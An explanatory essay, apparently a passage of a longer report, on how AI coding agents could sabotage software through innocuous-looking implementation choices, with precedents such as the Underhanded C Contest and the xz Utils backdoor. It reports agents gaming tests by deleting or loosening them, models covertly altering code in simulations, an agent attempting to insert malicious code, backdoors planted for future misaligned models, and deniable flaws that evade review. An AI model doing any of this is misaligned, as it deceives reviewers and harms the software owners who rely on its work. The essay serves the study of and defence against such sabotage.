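# Sabotage by AI coding agents through choices between equivalent implementations

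## What coding agents decide and what review checks

A coding agent is an AI model that reads and edits a program's files, runs commands and submits changes with little step-by-step direction. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. Somebody asks for a feature or a repair in a few sentences, and the agent decides whatever the request leaves open, such as which packages the program will rely on, which settings to leave alone, which company's service to call and how to write the code. Usually several options work equally well as far as anyone has checked, but they can differ in how easily an attacker could get in or how much it would cost to switch suppliers later.

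Sabotage through choices between equivalent implementations would be deliberate harm in which each decision, taken alone, looks like ordinary engineering. A model might do this on its own, or a person might steer it into doing so. The concern is recent because this kind of sabotage requires agents that make most of the small decisions in a codebase, and people made nearly all of those decisions before 2025. The seriousness of the risk depends first on how much agents decide and how much of that a reviewer can see.

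### How much code agents write

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. *When AI builds itself*, published by the company, reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged, or accepted, into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August and quoted in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), says that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production codebases.

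Such shares depend on what is counted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said earlier that AI was writing 90% of the code on many of the company's teams. The safety group Redwood Research concluded in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that the figure held for a minority of teams and that the company-wide average was more like 50% of merged lines. Lines are also a poor measure of work done. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For review, though, the volume of code is what matters, because someone has to read those lines. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot keep up with what Claude produces.

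Figures for the use of coding agents outside Anthropic are less precise. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) attributes 136.1 million contributions on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, to coding agents as of late August, 77% of them to Claude Code. The firm counts different units for different agents, so the percentage is little more than a sign of concentration. Concentration matters because if one agent tends to choose a certain package or supplier, that choice appears in a great many projects at once. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects in which coding agents are active has more than doubled since late 2025.

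### From request to merged code

An agent's work typically starts from an issue, a short description of a bug or a requested feature. The agent searches the codebase for the relevant files and reads any project rules, standing instructions the team keeps in a text file. It then edits code, installs any packages it needs, runs the tests, reads the errors and tries again. When the tests pass, it submits a patch, which is a proposed change to the code. On GitHub, the patch appears as a pull request, a page that shows the added and removed lines under a description that the agent often writes.

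Some of an agent's decisions take effect before anyone sees the patch. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet*, from the software security nonprofit OWASP, notes that many developers let their agents run without confirming each step. The agent then installs packages and runs commands with the developer's permissions.

The patch goes through two checks before it enters the codebase. One is testing. Tests are small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cover only the cases somebody thought to include, and agents can weaken them. According to OWASP, agents have made a failing test suite pass by deleting tests or loosening what they require. When the same agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests give no independent assurance.

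The other check is review, in which a person or an AI reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. At Anthropic an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change for bugs and security flaws. When the company ran this reviewer over its past changes, it found that the tool would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That is a real gain over the engineers who had let those bugs through. It also leaves about two thirds, and these were presumably honest mistakes that nobody had tried to conceal. (How often reviewers miss deliberate sabotage is a separate question, with experiments of its own.)

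Code that passes its tests can still fail review. The evaluation nonprofit METR (2026) had four maintainers, the people responsible for an open-source project, judge 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that normally grades patches by automated tests alone. The maintainers would have rejected many of the patches that passed the tests. They also judged 47 human-written patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them, which suggests that whether a patch is accepted depends partly on who reviews it and when.

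FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, tests whether a maintainer would merge an agent's code, with correctness as the bare minimum (Lu, Pan and colleagues, *Introducing FrontierCode*, 2026). Each task pairs a real codebase with a single issue, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*. The agent works alone, and graders then apply tests it has not seen and a list of criteria that a maintainer wrote, including whether the patch follows the project's conventions. For the current version, *FrontierCode 2.0* (Cognition, 2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task.

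Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first in Cognition's October ranking with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 42.8% and Kimi K3 at 17.7%. In November, Anthropic published a comparison in which its new Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 41.1%. Franzen (2026) points out in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable ran at a higher effort setting than Carbon, so the gap between them is hard to interpret. All these percentages are weighted scores over the criteria, not merge rates, and a patch that fails any blocking criterion gets zero.

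On the benchmark, Cognition finds that models struggle with unstated constraints and with the long-term consequences of their changes. For example, one criterion concerns a bug that the request mentions in one part of the code but that also exists in a neighbouring part. A patch that repairs only the first instance satisfies the literal request but not the criterion. While Cognition was auditing the tasks, an agent also found a security vulnerability (a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owner forbids) in the project's own solution to one of them, which suggests that human review can miss such flaws too. Ordinary reviewers also lack the detailed criteria that the benchmark's graders use, which took days to prepare.

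### Functional equivalence

Two programs are functionally equivalent if they give the same results on every input that the specification and the tests cover. They may no longer be equivalent if the checks are extended to another input, such as a malformed email address, because the programs may handle it differently.

Larger test suites make it harder to hide differences between implementations, but only differences that appear in a program's results. Ordinary tests don't check who maintains a package, what else an access key unlocks, or what a service will charge next year. Checking these requires other methods, such as scanning permissions or looking at a package's history.

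In a harmless case, a company asks an agent to email last week's sales totals to its sales team every Monday at eight. The tests run the job against a trial inbox and check that one message arrives on schedule, at the right addresses, with the right totals. The agent could build the job using the standard library that comes with the programming language, a package by outside developers, or the email service of a cloud vendor, a company that rents out computing over the internet.

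| | (a) Standard library | (b) Third-party package | (c) Cloud vendor's service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Outside code trusted | Nothing new: the language itself and the mail server the company already uses | The package and every further package it pulls in | The vendor's connecting package, and a service whose code the customer cannot read |
| Default permissions | Those of the account that runs the job, plus a mail password | The same, and the package's code normally gets them too | Whatever the vendor's access key allows, from sending as one address to far more |
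| Cost of leaving | Low: point the job at another mail server | Moderate: rewrite the parts that call the package | Highest: new sending code, new keys and a new sender registration, plus a new schedule if the vendor runs that |

Version (a) looks safest by the criteria in the table, but it leaves the agent the most code to write and the most to get wrong. Thousands of teams may have used a popular package for years. The cloud service handles bounced messages and keeps delivery records, and if a company already runs everything with that vendor, using the service makes leaving only slightly harder. A reviewer who asks whether the choice is reasonable should answer yes in all three cases, so any one such choice is very weak evidence of anything, good or bad.

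### Four kinds of latitude

Latitude is the set of decisions that the request, the project rules and the tests leave to the agent, and it is greatest at the start of a project. Ong's *How AI Coding Agents Actually Choose Your Stack* quotes Claude Code's standing instructions to follow a project's existing patterns and libraries. A new project has none, so the agent relies on what the model learned in training. A user who asks for a starter app gets one with a framework, a database, a login system and a hosting company already in place. These choices are also among the hardest to reverse later.

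Dependencies are outside code, usually packages, that a program needs to run. A reader of a single patch can see that the agent added one, because its name appears in the project's list of packages, but the package's code is stored elsewhere. Any other packages it requires appear, if at all, in a lockfile, a machine-generated list of exact versions that few people read line by line. OWASP advises checking a suggested package's age, downloads and maintainers before installing it, none of which the patch shows.

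Defaults are the settings that apply when nobody chooses another. They are the hardest of the four to see because a patch shows only what the agent wrote, not the defaults it left in place. For instance, Python's built-in mail library opens an unencrypted connection unless the program asks for encryption. In version (a) of the email job, that weakness would be a missing line. The message would still arrive and the tests would pass, so only a reader who knew the library would notice.

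Configuration covers the settings that someone writes down, such as who may open a storage folder, how long a login lasts, and what the automated build system can reach. Reviewers can see these settings in the codebase, but not if they are in a vendor's control panel. Agents routinely change configuration files and lockfiles that weren't part of the request, and reviewers focused on the requested change overlook these edits. OWASP calls this the most common review failure in agentic coding.

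Implementation style is how the code does its work once the packages and settings are fixed, such as whether it reuses an existing function or writes a new one, and how it handles errors. These choices are all visible in the patch, but judging them requires knowing the rest of the codebase. The software company Hyrax (2026) retells a FrontierCode case in which Claude Opus 4.8 mixed two ways of printing warnings, the project's own logging command and a generic one. The program behaved the same either way, but if the project later changes how it records warnings, the lines that use the generic command may no longer fit.

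A reviewer who reads only one patch cannot see whether an agent keeps making any of these choices the same way. If an agent picks the same cloud vendor in thirty patches over a year, and a different person reviews each patch, each reviewer sees one reasonable choice.

### Sabotage, steering, bias and accident

Suppose a patch makes the email job send through the cloud service, using an access key that gives access to far more than email. This patch could have come about in four quite different ways.

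The model might have chosen the harmful implementation on purpose. There is at least laboratory evidence that models can do this, since Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe simulations in which frontier models, acting as autonomous agents, covertly changed code. Or an outsider might have steered the model. Agents read a lot of text that strangers can write, including issues, documentation and web pages, and OWASP warns that an agent may follow instructions it finds there. Changes to project rules have a more lasting effect because they influence every later session. Both cases count as sabotage because the model or the outsider intended the harm.

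A biased model systematically favours certain options without any such aim. Provider bias means favouring one company's services when the request names none. Ong attributes agents' choices mainly to what was common in the training data, and to a lesser extent to the software already installed on the machine and to vendors who write documentation and rule files for agents to read. (Ong's firm, Amplifying, sells such measurements to vendors, so it has some interest in the effect being large.) Vendor influence makes the distinction between bias and steering a little less clear, because the vendor acts deliberately. But the vendor usually acts openly, and does so to win customers rather than to weaken anyone's software.

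The remaining possibility is that the agent copied a broad permission from an example by accident. Agents also suggest packages that do not exist, and package versions with flaws that became public after their training. They suggest outdated versions so regularly that this could be called a bias towards the past, but it does not favour anyone.

The patch is the same in all four cases, and so is the immediate repair, a narrower key, but what the company should do next depends on the cause. After an accident, an automated permission check may be enough. If the cause was a bias, a line in the project rules can counter it. If the agent was steered, the company should find the text that carried the instructions and whatever else the agent did after reading it. If the model acted on its own purpose, every other patch it wrote is suspect, which could be most of the codebase if it writes most of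 the company's code.

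## Four views of the danger

People who work on coding agents disagree about which of these causes to worry about most. Some think a model might sabotage code of its own accord. Others fear whoever trains or steers the model. A third group expects the damage to be unintended and to come from large numbers of careless choices. A fourth thinks good engineering habits are enough for now. These views are compatible, but depending on which it emphasizes, a company would focus on monitoring the model, choosing its supplier, scanning its output, or doing ordinary security work properly.

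### The model itself

In its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic argues for planning against the model. If AI developers or governments let models write much of their critical code, a model could use that access to insert and exploit vulnerabilities or to manipulate the organisation's decisions. The company thinks this is very unlikely as long as models are unreliable at complex technical work and people stay heavily involved in reviewing it. If models did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior engineers do, Anthropic would consider serious harm "highly plausible", with the likelihood depending on whether the models had dangerous goals and how closely people monitored them. Anthropic is partway to that second situation, since Claude now writes most of its merged code but the company still reviews it.

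Anthropic's list of routes to catastrophe includes "Code backdoors to help future misaligned models". A backdoor is a way into a system that someone deliberately creates without the owner's knowledge, and a misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The model that plants the backdoor doesn't have to use it, because a more capable successor could. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pairs this route with poisoning future models' training data, because in both a current model would help a later one. The route appeared in the pilot report (Anthropic, 2025) and was still on the list in August 2026.

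Anthropic accepts that a model could in principle decide it must not get caught, and then do nothing noticeable for many months after release. That possibility makes a clean record less reassuring. However, Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that a model would arrive at this strategy without smaller failures exposing it first.

Anthropic does not expect its current models to do any of this. It put the overall risk from Opus 4.6 at "very low but not negligible", and its *System Card* (2026) for two September models raised the rating to low. The argument is therefore for preparing early, while mistakes still do little harm. It applies much more to AI developers and governments than to a company that uses an agent for routine work such as emailing weekly sales totals. Anthropic also counts inadvertent harm by a model as "sabotage", so its reports cover some of what other people would call accidents.

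### Whoever steers the model

Anthropic's sabotage report leaves out threats in which people's harmful intentions play a central role. Others consider these threats the main danger. A model's habits come from its training, so anyone who controls the training could weaken the code the model writes for every customer, or only for chosen ones. That could be the developer, a state with power over the developer, or an outsider who poisons the training data with examples that teach the model a desired behaviour.

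The security company CrowdStrike reports in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) that the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code more often when its instructions mentioned subjects that are politically sensitive in China, even though those subjects were irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike argues that a systematic weakness in any coding assistant would be serious and widespread, because so many developers now use these assistants, often on valuable source code. It advises companies to test an agent in the setting where they will use it, rather than rely on public benchmarks alone.

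CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code, and suggests that the flaws may be an unintended side effect of training for political conformity. Luria (2026), in *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries*, makes a similar argument about Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder, attributing the problem to the political alignment in the model's weights. Luria's company, Hirundo, has released a modified version of the model that it says fixes the problem. The anoni.net community had found no independent replication as of 1 November, according to its *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026).

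In American politics the argument comes from Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. On 20 November the two committees released "Beijing's AI Playbook" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), a report on Chinese open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. Over seven months the committees obtained documents and briefings from three American companies that use such models: Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

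The chairs begin with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned in 2012 that their equipment threatened American networks, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairs expect AI models to be harder to find than radio equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing where it came from. They also argue that anyone who adopts a model takes on the priorities and assumptions of the people who trained it.

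The chairs say China wants this dependence. They cite an instruction from its State Council to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy who describe combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". The leading Chinese developers are losing a lot of money with state support, and some of their newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. The chairs take this to mean that the developers have begun to charge for the dependence they created.

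A further finding is that Chinese models' behaviour and security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This finding bears most directly on sabotage, but it is hard to test as worded, because a clean result on an ordinary evaluation could not refute a claim about what those evaluations miss.

The companies' accounts partly support the chairs' warning about dependence. DoorDash estimated that one Chinese model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months to replace, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). But DoorDash and Airbnb had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. Airbnb runs its versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, and the committees accept that this substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China. Running a model in the United States does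 not change the code it writes, however, because the model is the same wherever it runs. This matters most for Anysphere, whose Cursor coding model builds on Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, according to Luria.

The chairs' concern about lock-in is mostly about dependence on the model itself. A coding agent could also make a company dependent on one supplier by filling its codebase with that supplier's packages and services, and that dependence would remain after the company changed models.

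Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, writes that the report makes 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight programme, an "AI bill of materials", systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and a ban on using those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will "as always" ignore security for a lower initial cost.

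In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026), Chinese industry experts had already called the inquiry politically driven in August and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. Whatever the chairs' motives, the danger they describe does not depend on the country. An insider at an American developer could also tamper with training, or an outsider could poison the data. Anthropic says in the sabotage report that it cannot definitively rule out intentional sabotage of its own training, and argues in its August 2026 report that the risk from "deliberately engineered misalignment" is low.

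### Carelessness repeated at scale

Researchers who measure what agents write usually look for bias and carelessness, and their concerns don't depend on a hostile party. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* that choosing packages should count as a separate skill. A patch can pass every test and still add a library that duplicates an existing one, use a version that company rules forbid, or make later repairs harder. Most benchmarks treat such choices as by-products of a working solution. In a preliminary count, the researchers found that agents picked package versions with publicly known flaws more often than people did, and they describe the security consequences as "invisible to test-focused evaluation".

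Others find the same weakness in the code that agents write themselves. A study that the security company Checkmarx funded found that leading models produce working code far more often than secure code, as reported by Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*. (Checkmarx sells application security, though it says it did not design the tests or influence the conclusions.)

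The number of choices makes this more than a complaint about quality. Suppose an agent makes a thousand package choices a year for one company and gets one in fifty wrong, so the company takes on 20 weak packages. A reviewer who checks ten of the choices has about an 82% chance of seeing no bad one, and would reasonably conclude that the agent is doing fine. An attacker who learns to exploit one of those packages can try the same attack on every other company whose agent makes the same mistake.

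This view requires the fewest assumptions. Its holders only need to show that models make errors often enough, and write enough code, to be dangerous. They don't need to show that a model has goals or that a government has interfered with it. They also need a fair comparison with human programmers, who pick outdated packages and write insecure code too.

### Ordinary engineering discipline

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw an agent under test try to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent had not been instructed to do this, and a human maintainer refused the code. AISI's *Incident Report* still gives organisations conventional advice: "The most effective response remains standard cyber hygiene". It recommends that they put the security basics in place and take care when they verify outside code.

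There is a good argument for this view. A company that gives each program only the access it needs would narrow the email job's access key regardless of why the agent chose it. Software teams have long needed protection against colleagues in a hurry and contributors they have never met, and they can apply many of the same measures to an agent without first determining the model's goals.

However, AISI addressed its advice to organisations that might encounter such agents from outside, and applying it to a company whose own agent writes most of its code is an extrapolation. The qualifier "for now" is also essential to the position, because AISI observed that the margin was narrow in several cases and rested on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

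Some measurements of agents' habits also support this view. In *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Twist and Zhang (2026) found that agents rarely add new packages to a project, and they describe this behaviour as conservative and "risk-conscious". They also allow that agents may simply have trouble installing packages, in which case the restraint could disappear as agents get better at it. Twist and Zhang used the same collection of agent-written pull requests as Singla and colleagues, so the two teams' different impressions come largely from what they chose to count.

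### Where the views part

Hardly any of these organisations holds only one of the four views. Anthropic plans for models with dangerous goals, engineered misalignment and innocent mistakes. CrowdStrike looked for political bias but later favoured an unintended side effect as the explanation. AISI recommends basic measures, but one of its researchers also co-authored the simulations in which Lynch and colleagues had agents covertly change code. Comparing what each view would lead someone to expect is therefore more useful than sorting the organisations by view. The expectations below are inferences from the views' assumptions, not forecasts by their holders.

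| Question | The model itself | Whoever steers it | Carelessness at scale | Ordinary discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can harmful code pass as an ordinary choice? | Yes, if the model is capable enough | Yes, and an attacker can plan for it | Yes, routinely and by accident | Sometimes, mainly where teams skip the basics |
| Do everyday choices add up to weaker software? | Possibly, but one backdoor could be enough | Only where someone has tilted them | Yes, measurably | No more than people's choices do |
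| Do they create lock-in? | No clear prediction | Yes, towards whatever the steerer wants | Yes, towards whatever was common in training | Little, as agents mostly follow the existing project |
| Would a model sabotage code on purpose? | In some situations, yes | Only if someone trained or told it to | Rarely, and errors matter more | Too rarely or clumsily to need special defences |
| Would review catch it? | Not reliably | Not by reading one patch at a time | Often not, since reviewers miss honest flaws too | Usually, with other safeguards behind it |
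| Can anyone establish intent? | Sometimes, by studying the model | Sometimes, by comparing what different customers get | Seldom, and the repair rarely depends on it | Seldom, and the safeguards work without it |

In all four views, it matters whether harmful code can pass as an ordinary implementation choice, mostly because the new danger depends on it. If it can't, a saboteur has to write code that a competent reviewer would recognise as harmful, which is a smaller and more familiar danger. Evidence that such sabotage is possible would not show that any model or government is doing it.

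The dispute over whether small choices add up is partly about what to measure. Suppose agents make as many mistakes per patch as people do, but a company now merges eight times as many patches. Someone who trusts ordinary discipline would be right that agents are no worse than people, and someone worried about scale would be right that the company has eight times as many flaws to find. Settling the matter requires considering error rates together with the volume of code and the time available to check it.

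Lock-in can be tested more cleanly. If developers steer their models towards their own services, each company's model should favour that company's services. If the preference comes from what was common in the training data, models from rival companies should tend to favour the same popular products, even when a competitor makes them. If agents mostly follow what a project already uses, they should show strong preferences in new projects and weaker ones in existing projects.

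A model's ability to sabotage code deliberately is different from its propensity to do so, meaning how often it does it of its own accord. Researchers can show the ability by building a situation that invites sabotage, but the case for worrying about the model itself depends on the propensity. The right remedy also depends on which models have this propensity. If models from several countries sabotage code under similar pressures, replacing a Chinese model with an American one will not help much. If only models that someone has tampered with do it, then a model's origin and training deserve most of the attention.

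How much protection review gives depends partly on whether reviewers can recognise intent. Suppose they catch nine out of ten sabotaged patches, and a model makes five independent attempts. The chance that at least one patch gets through is about 41%, but the chance that all five do is only one in 100,000, so the reviewers will almost certainly catch at least one. They can then stop the agent and check everything else it wrote, but only if they recognise the patch as sabotage. If they take it for an honest mistake, they will ask for a correction and the agent will carry on. Ordinary discipline would still limit the damage from any patch that got through, but nobody would know to look for it.

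## Can harmful code pass as an ordinary choice? Contests and past attacks

The Underhanded C Contest, which ran eight times between 2005 and 2015, asked programmers to write harmful code that a reviewer would take for an honest mistake. The winners showed that skilled people can do this, at least in a short program. But a disguised mistake is not quite the same as a harmful choice between options that all look sound. Three cases outside the contest provide some evidence about such choices: a study that sent flawed patches to Linux developers, the backdoor in the compression software xz Utils, and the best precedent, a weak random-number generator that became a US government standard.

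### The Underhanded C Contest

Scott Craver, an information security professor at Binghamton University, started the Underhanded C Contest in 2005. He took the idea from the 2004 Obfuscated V contest, in which Daniel Horn asked for a simple vote-counting program that miscounted on election day. According to the Underhanded C Contest's *FAQ*, Craver was greatly impressed that even a short program could escape notice in testing by failing only on a specific day. His contest used C, which gives programmers direct control of the computer's memory and many ways to misuse it.

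Entrants had to make their code "as readable, clear, innocent and straightforward as possible" while having it do something specific and harmful. The main goal, wrote Craver (2014), in *The 7th Underhanded C Contest is now Open*, was source code that other programmers would pass after reading it. He set a new task for each edition:

| Year | What the program should do | What it should secretly do |
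|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Process an image | Mark the image with hidden identifying data |
| 2006 | Count the words in a text | Run far more slowly on some systems than on others |
| 2007 | Encrypt files | Leave a small share of them easy to crack |
| 2008 | Black out parts of an image | Leave those parts recoverable |
| 2009 | Route airline luggage | Misdirect a chosen bag |
| 2013 | Measure how closely two users of a social network are connected | Make the attacker seem closer to other people |
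| 2014 | Scan posts for a secret government surveillance request | Let outsiders learn who is under surveillance |
| 2015 | Check whether a nuclear warhead is real | Accept a fake |

According to the Underhanded C Contest (2014), the 2008 edition drew a record of over 100 entries and the 2013 edition drew over 40. In between, the contest lapsed for three years, and Craver did not announce the 2009 winners until April 2013. The prizes were small. The original was a case of beer, which the contest's *About* page calls "a huge mistake" because the first entries all came from outside the United States.

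For the 2015 contest, Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that tries to reduce the danger from nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction. The nonprofit put up $1,000, and The Register (2016) reported more than 40 entrants. In the task, two countries that don't trust each other need a program they both trust to confirm that a warhead contains the material it should. The Christian Science Monitor's *How developing and disguising software bugs can help cybersecurity* describes a similar, earlier case. The mathematician Gustavus Simmons examined a verification system designed for the SALT II arms treaty of the 1970s and found that inspectors could have used it to transmit the locations of missiles.

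Linus Åkesson of Sweden won the Underhanded C Contest. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the judges' criteria included brevity, readability and plausible deniability, and no standards existed for writing or reviewing code for arms control verification.

### Plausible deniability

Short, readable programs scored higher because a flaw is harder to hide in them. Errors that exploited the limits of human perception scored as well as those that exploited a quirk of the language. The judges also rewarded flaws that still looked innocent with syntax highlighting, and flaws that were likely to go unnoticed for a long time.

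The contest rule most relevant to sabotage gave a bug more points if, once found, it was "plausibly deniable as an innocent programming error". The rule existed by 2008, and in 2014 Craver considered it crucial because a programmer who deliberately leaked a secret surveillance request would be in serious trouble. One 2013 entry received only an honourable mention because its harmful line was too visible and, once noticed, obviously intentional.

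An author who disguises sabotage as a common mistake can plausibly deny intent even when reviewers find the flaw. Suppose one patch in a thousand contains an honest mistake of some common kind, and one in a million contains a deliberate imitation of it. Reviewers who find such a mistake would be right to assume it was honest, because the odds are a thousand to one.

Craver's favourite example of a dangerous flaw was an unintentional one. In 2005 Harri Hursti found that Diebold's voting machines checked at the start that the total number of votes was zero, but not that each candidate had zero, so one candidate could begin with 500 votes and another with minus 500. Checking the total and checking each candidate give the same result on an untampered machine, so the two are equivalent under ordinary testing. The code would have looked the same if a saboteur had chosen the weaker check on purpose.

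Disguising a flaw as an honest mistake can also make it easier to detect, because such a flaw usually resembles one that programmers often make, and automatic tools look for common mistakes. Wheeler (2020), in *Initial Analysis of Underhanded Source Code*, examined 40 entries to Horn's vote-counting contest for a US defence research institute. He picked five simple measures, such as turning on a compiler's warnings and restricting a few error-prone features of the language, and found that they would catch 30. They would have caught one more but for an apparent bug in a tool. He thought a human reviewer would find another six suspicious, which left three of the 40.

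That result somewhat overstates how well the defence works. Wheeler acknowledges that he chose the measures after looking at the entries, and he decided what would seem suspicious while knowing that every program was malicious. Even so, some of the flaws were hard to find. In four cases the organiser's published explanation of the flaw was wrong, misleading or impossible to match to the code. Wheeler got better at finding flaws with practice, and he suggests training reviewers on such samples.

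He also noticed that many winners of a later contest for cryptographic code exploited highly technical weaknesses in cryptography instead of common mistakes. He concluded that only specialists could review such code properly, and his five measures weren't aimed at those weaknesses.

The Underhanded C Contest's results don't provide a detection rate. Craver told the Monitor that fewer than half of the entries would fool him if he inspected them in the real world. Many were suspiciously long for tasks that should take little more than 100 lines. But this is one expert's guess about programs he already knew were malicious. A proper test would mix the entries with honest programs and not tell reviewers which were which. Outsiders can't easily run such a test because the contest's site shows only the winners and runners-up. Wheeler had asked for the full set of entries but had not received it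 when he published.

The programs are also short, which makes the results hard to apply to everyday work. A reviewer can study 100 lines far more closely than a large patch, so a flaw that survives such study is impressive. But in some years entrants had months and could design a whole program around the flaw, while a coding agent usually has to fit its changes into a project with its own tests and conventions.

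### The Minnesota patches

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested deniable flaws on reviewers who did not know about the test. Using false identities, they sent a few patches to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, according to HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum*. The patches looked like small, useful repairs but introduced flaws. The researchers called them "hypocrite commits" (a commit is a recorded change to a codebase) and wrote a paper about them for a leading security conference in 2021.

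The University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021) counts four patches, one of which was actually valid, and says that none got past review. A report quoted in Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith* counts five, from two false accounts.

This is good news for the maintainers but weak evidence that review catches such patches. If three of the four patches were flawed, reviewers who missed half of all such patches would still stop all three one time in eight. The patches were also unlike a coding agent's choice between, say, a package and a cloud service, because each contained a mistake that someone who knew the surrounding code could point to.

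The experiment became public in November 2020 because the researchers discussed their paper on Twitter. Four other researchers complained to the conference's chairs. The maintainers had never agreed to take part, and one of the four explained the objection in the comments on *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), on the Linux news site LWN, writing that wasting people's time without their consent harms them and that academics who want to deceive their subjects need close oversight from an independent committee. Wheeler, who had analysed the contest entries the year before, added that American research ethics treat informed consent as essential.

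Another commenter disagreed, comparing the study to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their staff, who don't consent individually either. Someone replied that a senior person has authorised those emails and that employees have usually accepted terms that allow them. Nobody with authority over the kernel had approved the Minnesota patches.

In April 2021 the maintainers received more patches from Minnesota that were clearly incorrect. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, took them for another experiment and banned contributions from the whole university. According to the university, however, the new patches came from a separate project whose researchers had sent them in good faith, although they were unnecessary and of poor quality. Reviewers who know that sabotage can be disguised as an honest mistake can be expected to make this kind of error.

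The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board, a panel of kernel developers, then organised a review of everything the university had contributed. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the review covered 435 commits and found 349 of them correct. The board thanked 85 developers for their help, which gives some idea of how much work follows when a contributor loses the maintainers' trust.

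The university apologised for what it called an "ill-conceived" study, and the researchers withdrew the paper. Cook (2021), writing for the board, thanked them for the apology. The board also recommended a document on good practice for researchers who work with kernel developers.

### xz Utils

xz Utils is free software for compressing files, and many other programs rely on it. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan began to send patches, according to Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024). They were routine repairs and improvements, and Cox thinks the early ones seem fine even in retrospect.

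From April 2022, people using other names complained on the project's mailing list that work was too slow and pressed Collin to hand the project over to someone else. He answered that long-term mental health problems had limited what he could do, and that Jia Tan might take on a bigger role. Many of the complainers used email addresses that have turned up nowhere else on the internet, so Cox thinks they were probably fake. By the end of 2022, 14 months after the first patch, Jia Tan could add code to the project directly, and in March 2023 Jia Tan published a release for the first time.

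In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that, on some Linux systems, would have let the attacker run any command on a machine without logging in. This was a supply-chain attack, which reaches victims through software they already trust. Jia Tan was by then a maintainer and could add the backdoor without anyone else's approval. A maintainer can reject a stranger's malicious code, as one did when an AI agent submitted some in 2026, but that safeguard fails if the attacker is the maintainer. The organisations that package software for Linux users then accepted the new version as a routine update. Debian, one of the largest, added it to its development version within two days.

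Andres Freund, a software developer, discovered the backdoor and privately warned Debian and other distributors on 28 March, 33 days after the first release that contained it. Cox's timeline records no reviewer who had objected to the code, but it does record that a tool that checks how programs use memory had begun to report errors in the new version on 4 March. By the time of Freund's warning, the backdoor had reached test versions of several Linux systems, but apparently nobody had exploited it, according to LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*. Xygeni's *XZ Backdoor Attack* reports that the security company Binarly still found it in a dozen old Debian images in August 2025.

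A routine cleanup nearly stopped the attack by accident. On 29 February, a developer who apparently did not suspect xz proposed that another widely used component stop loading xz's code, as part of a general effort to reduce dependencies. The project accepted the change on 5 March, and Cox thinks it would have defeated the backdoor. This supports the view that good engineering habits protect against attackers nobody has noticed, although the backdoored version was already in circulation.

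The xz attack is only a partial precedent for sabotage through equivalent choices, because it depended on hidden code. The backdoor was not in any source file that a reviewer would normally read, and some of the code that activated it was in the packaged release but not in the public codebase. No one who found it could have mistaken it for a reasonable engineering decision.

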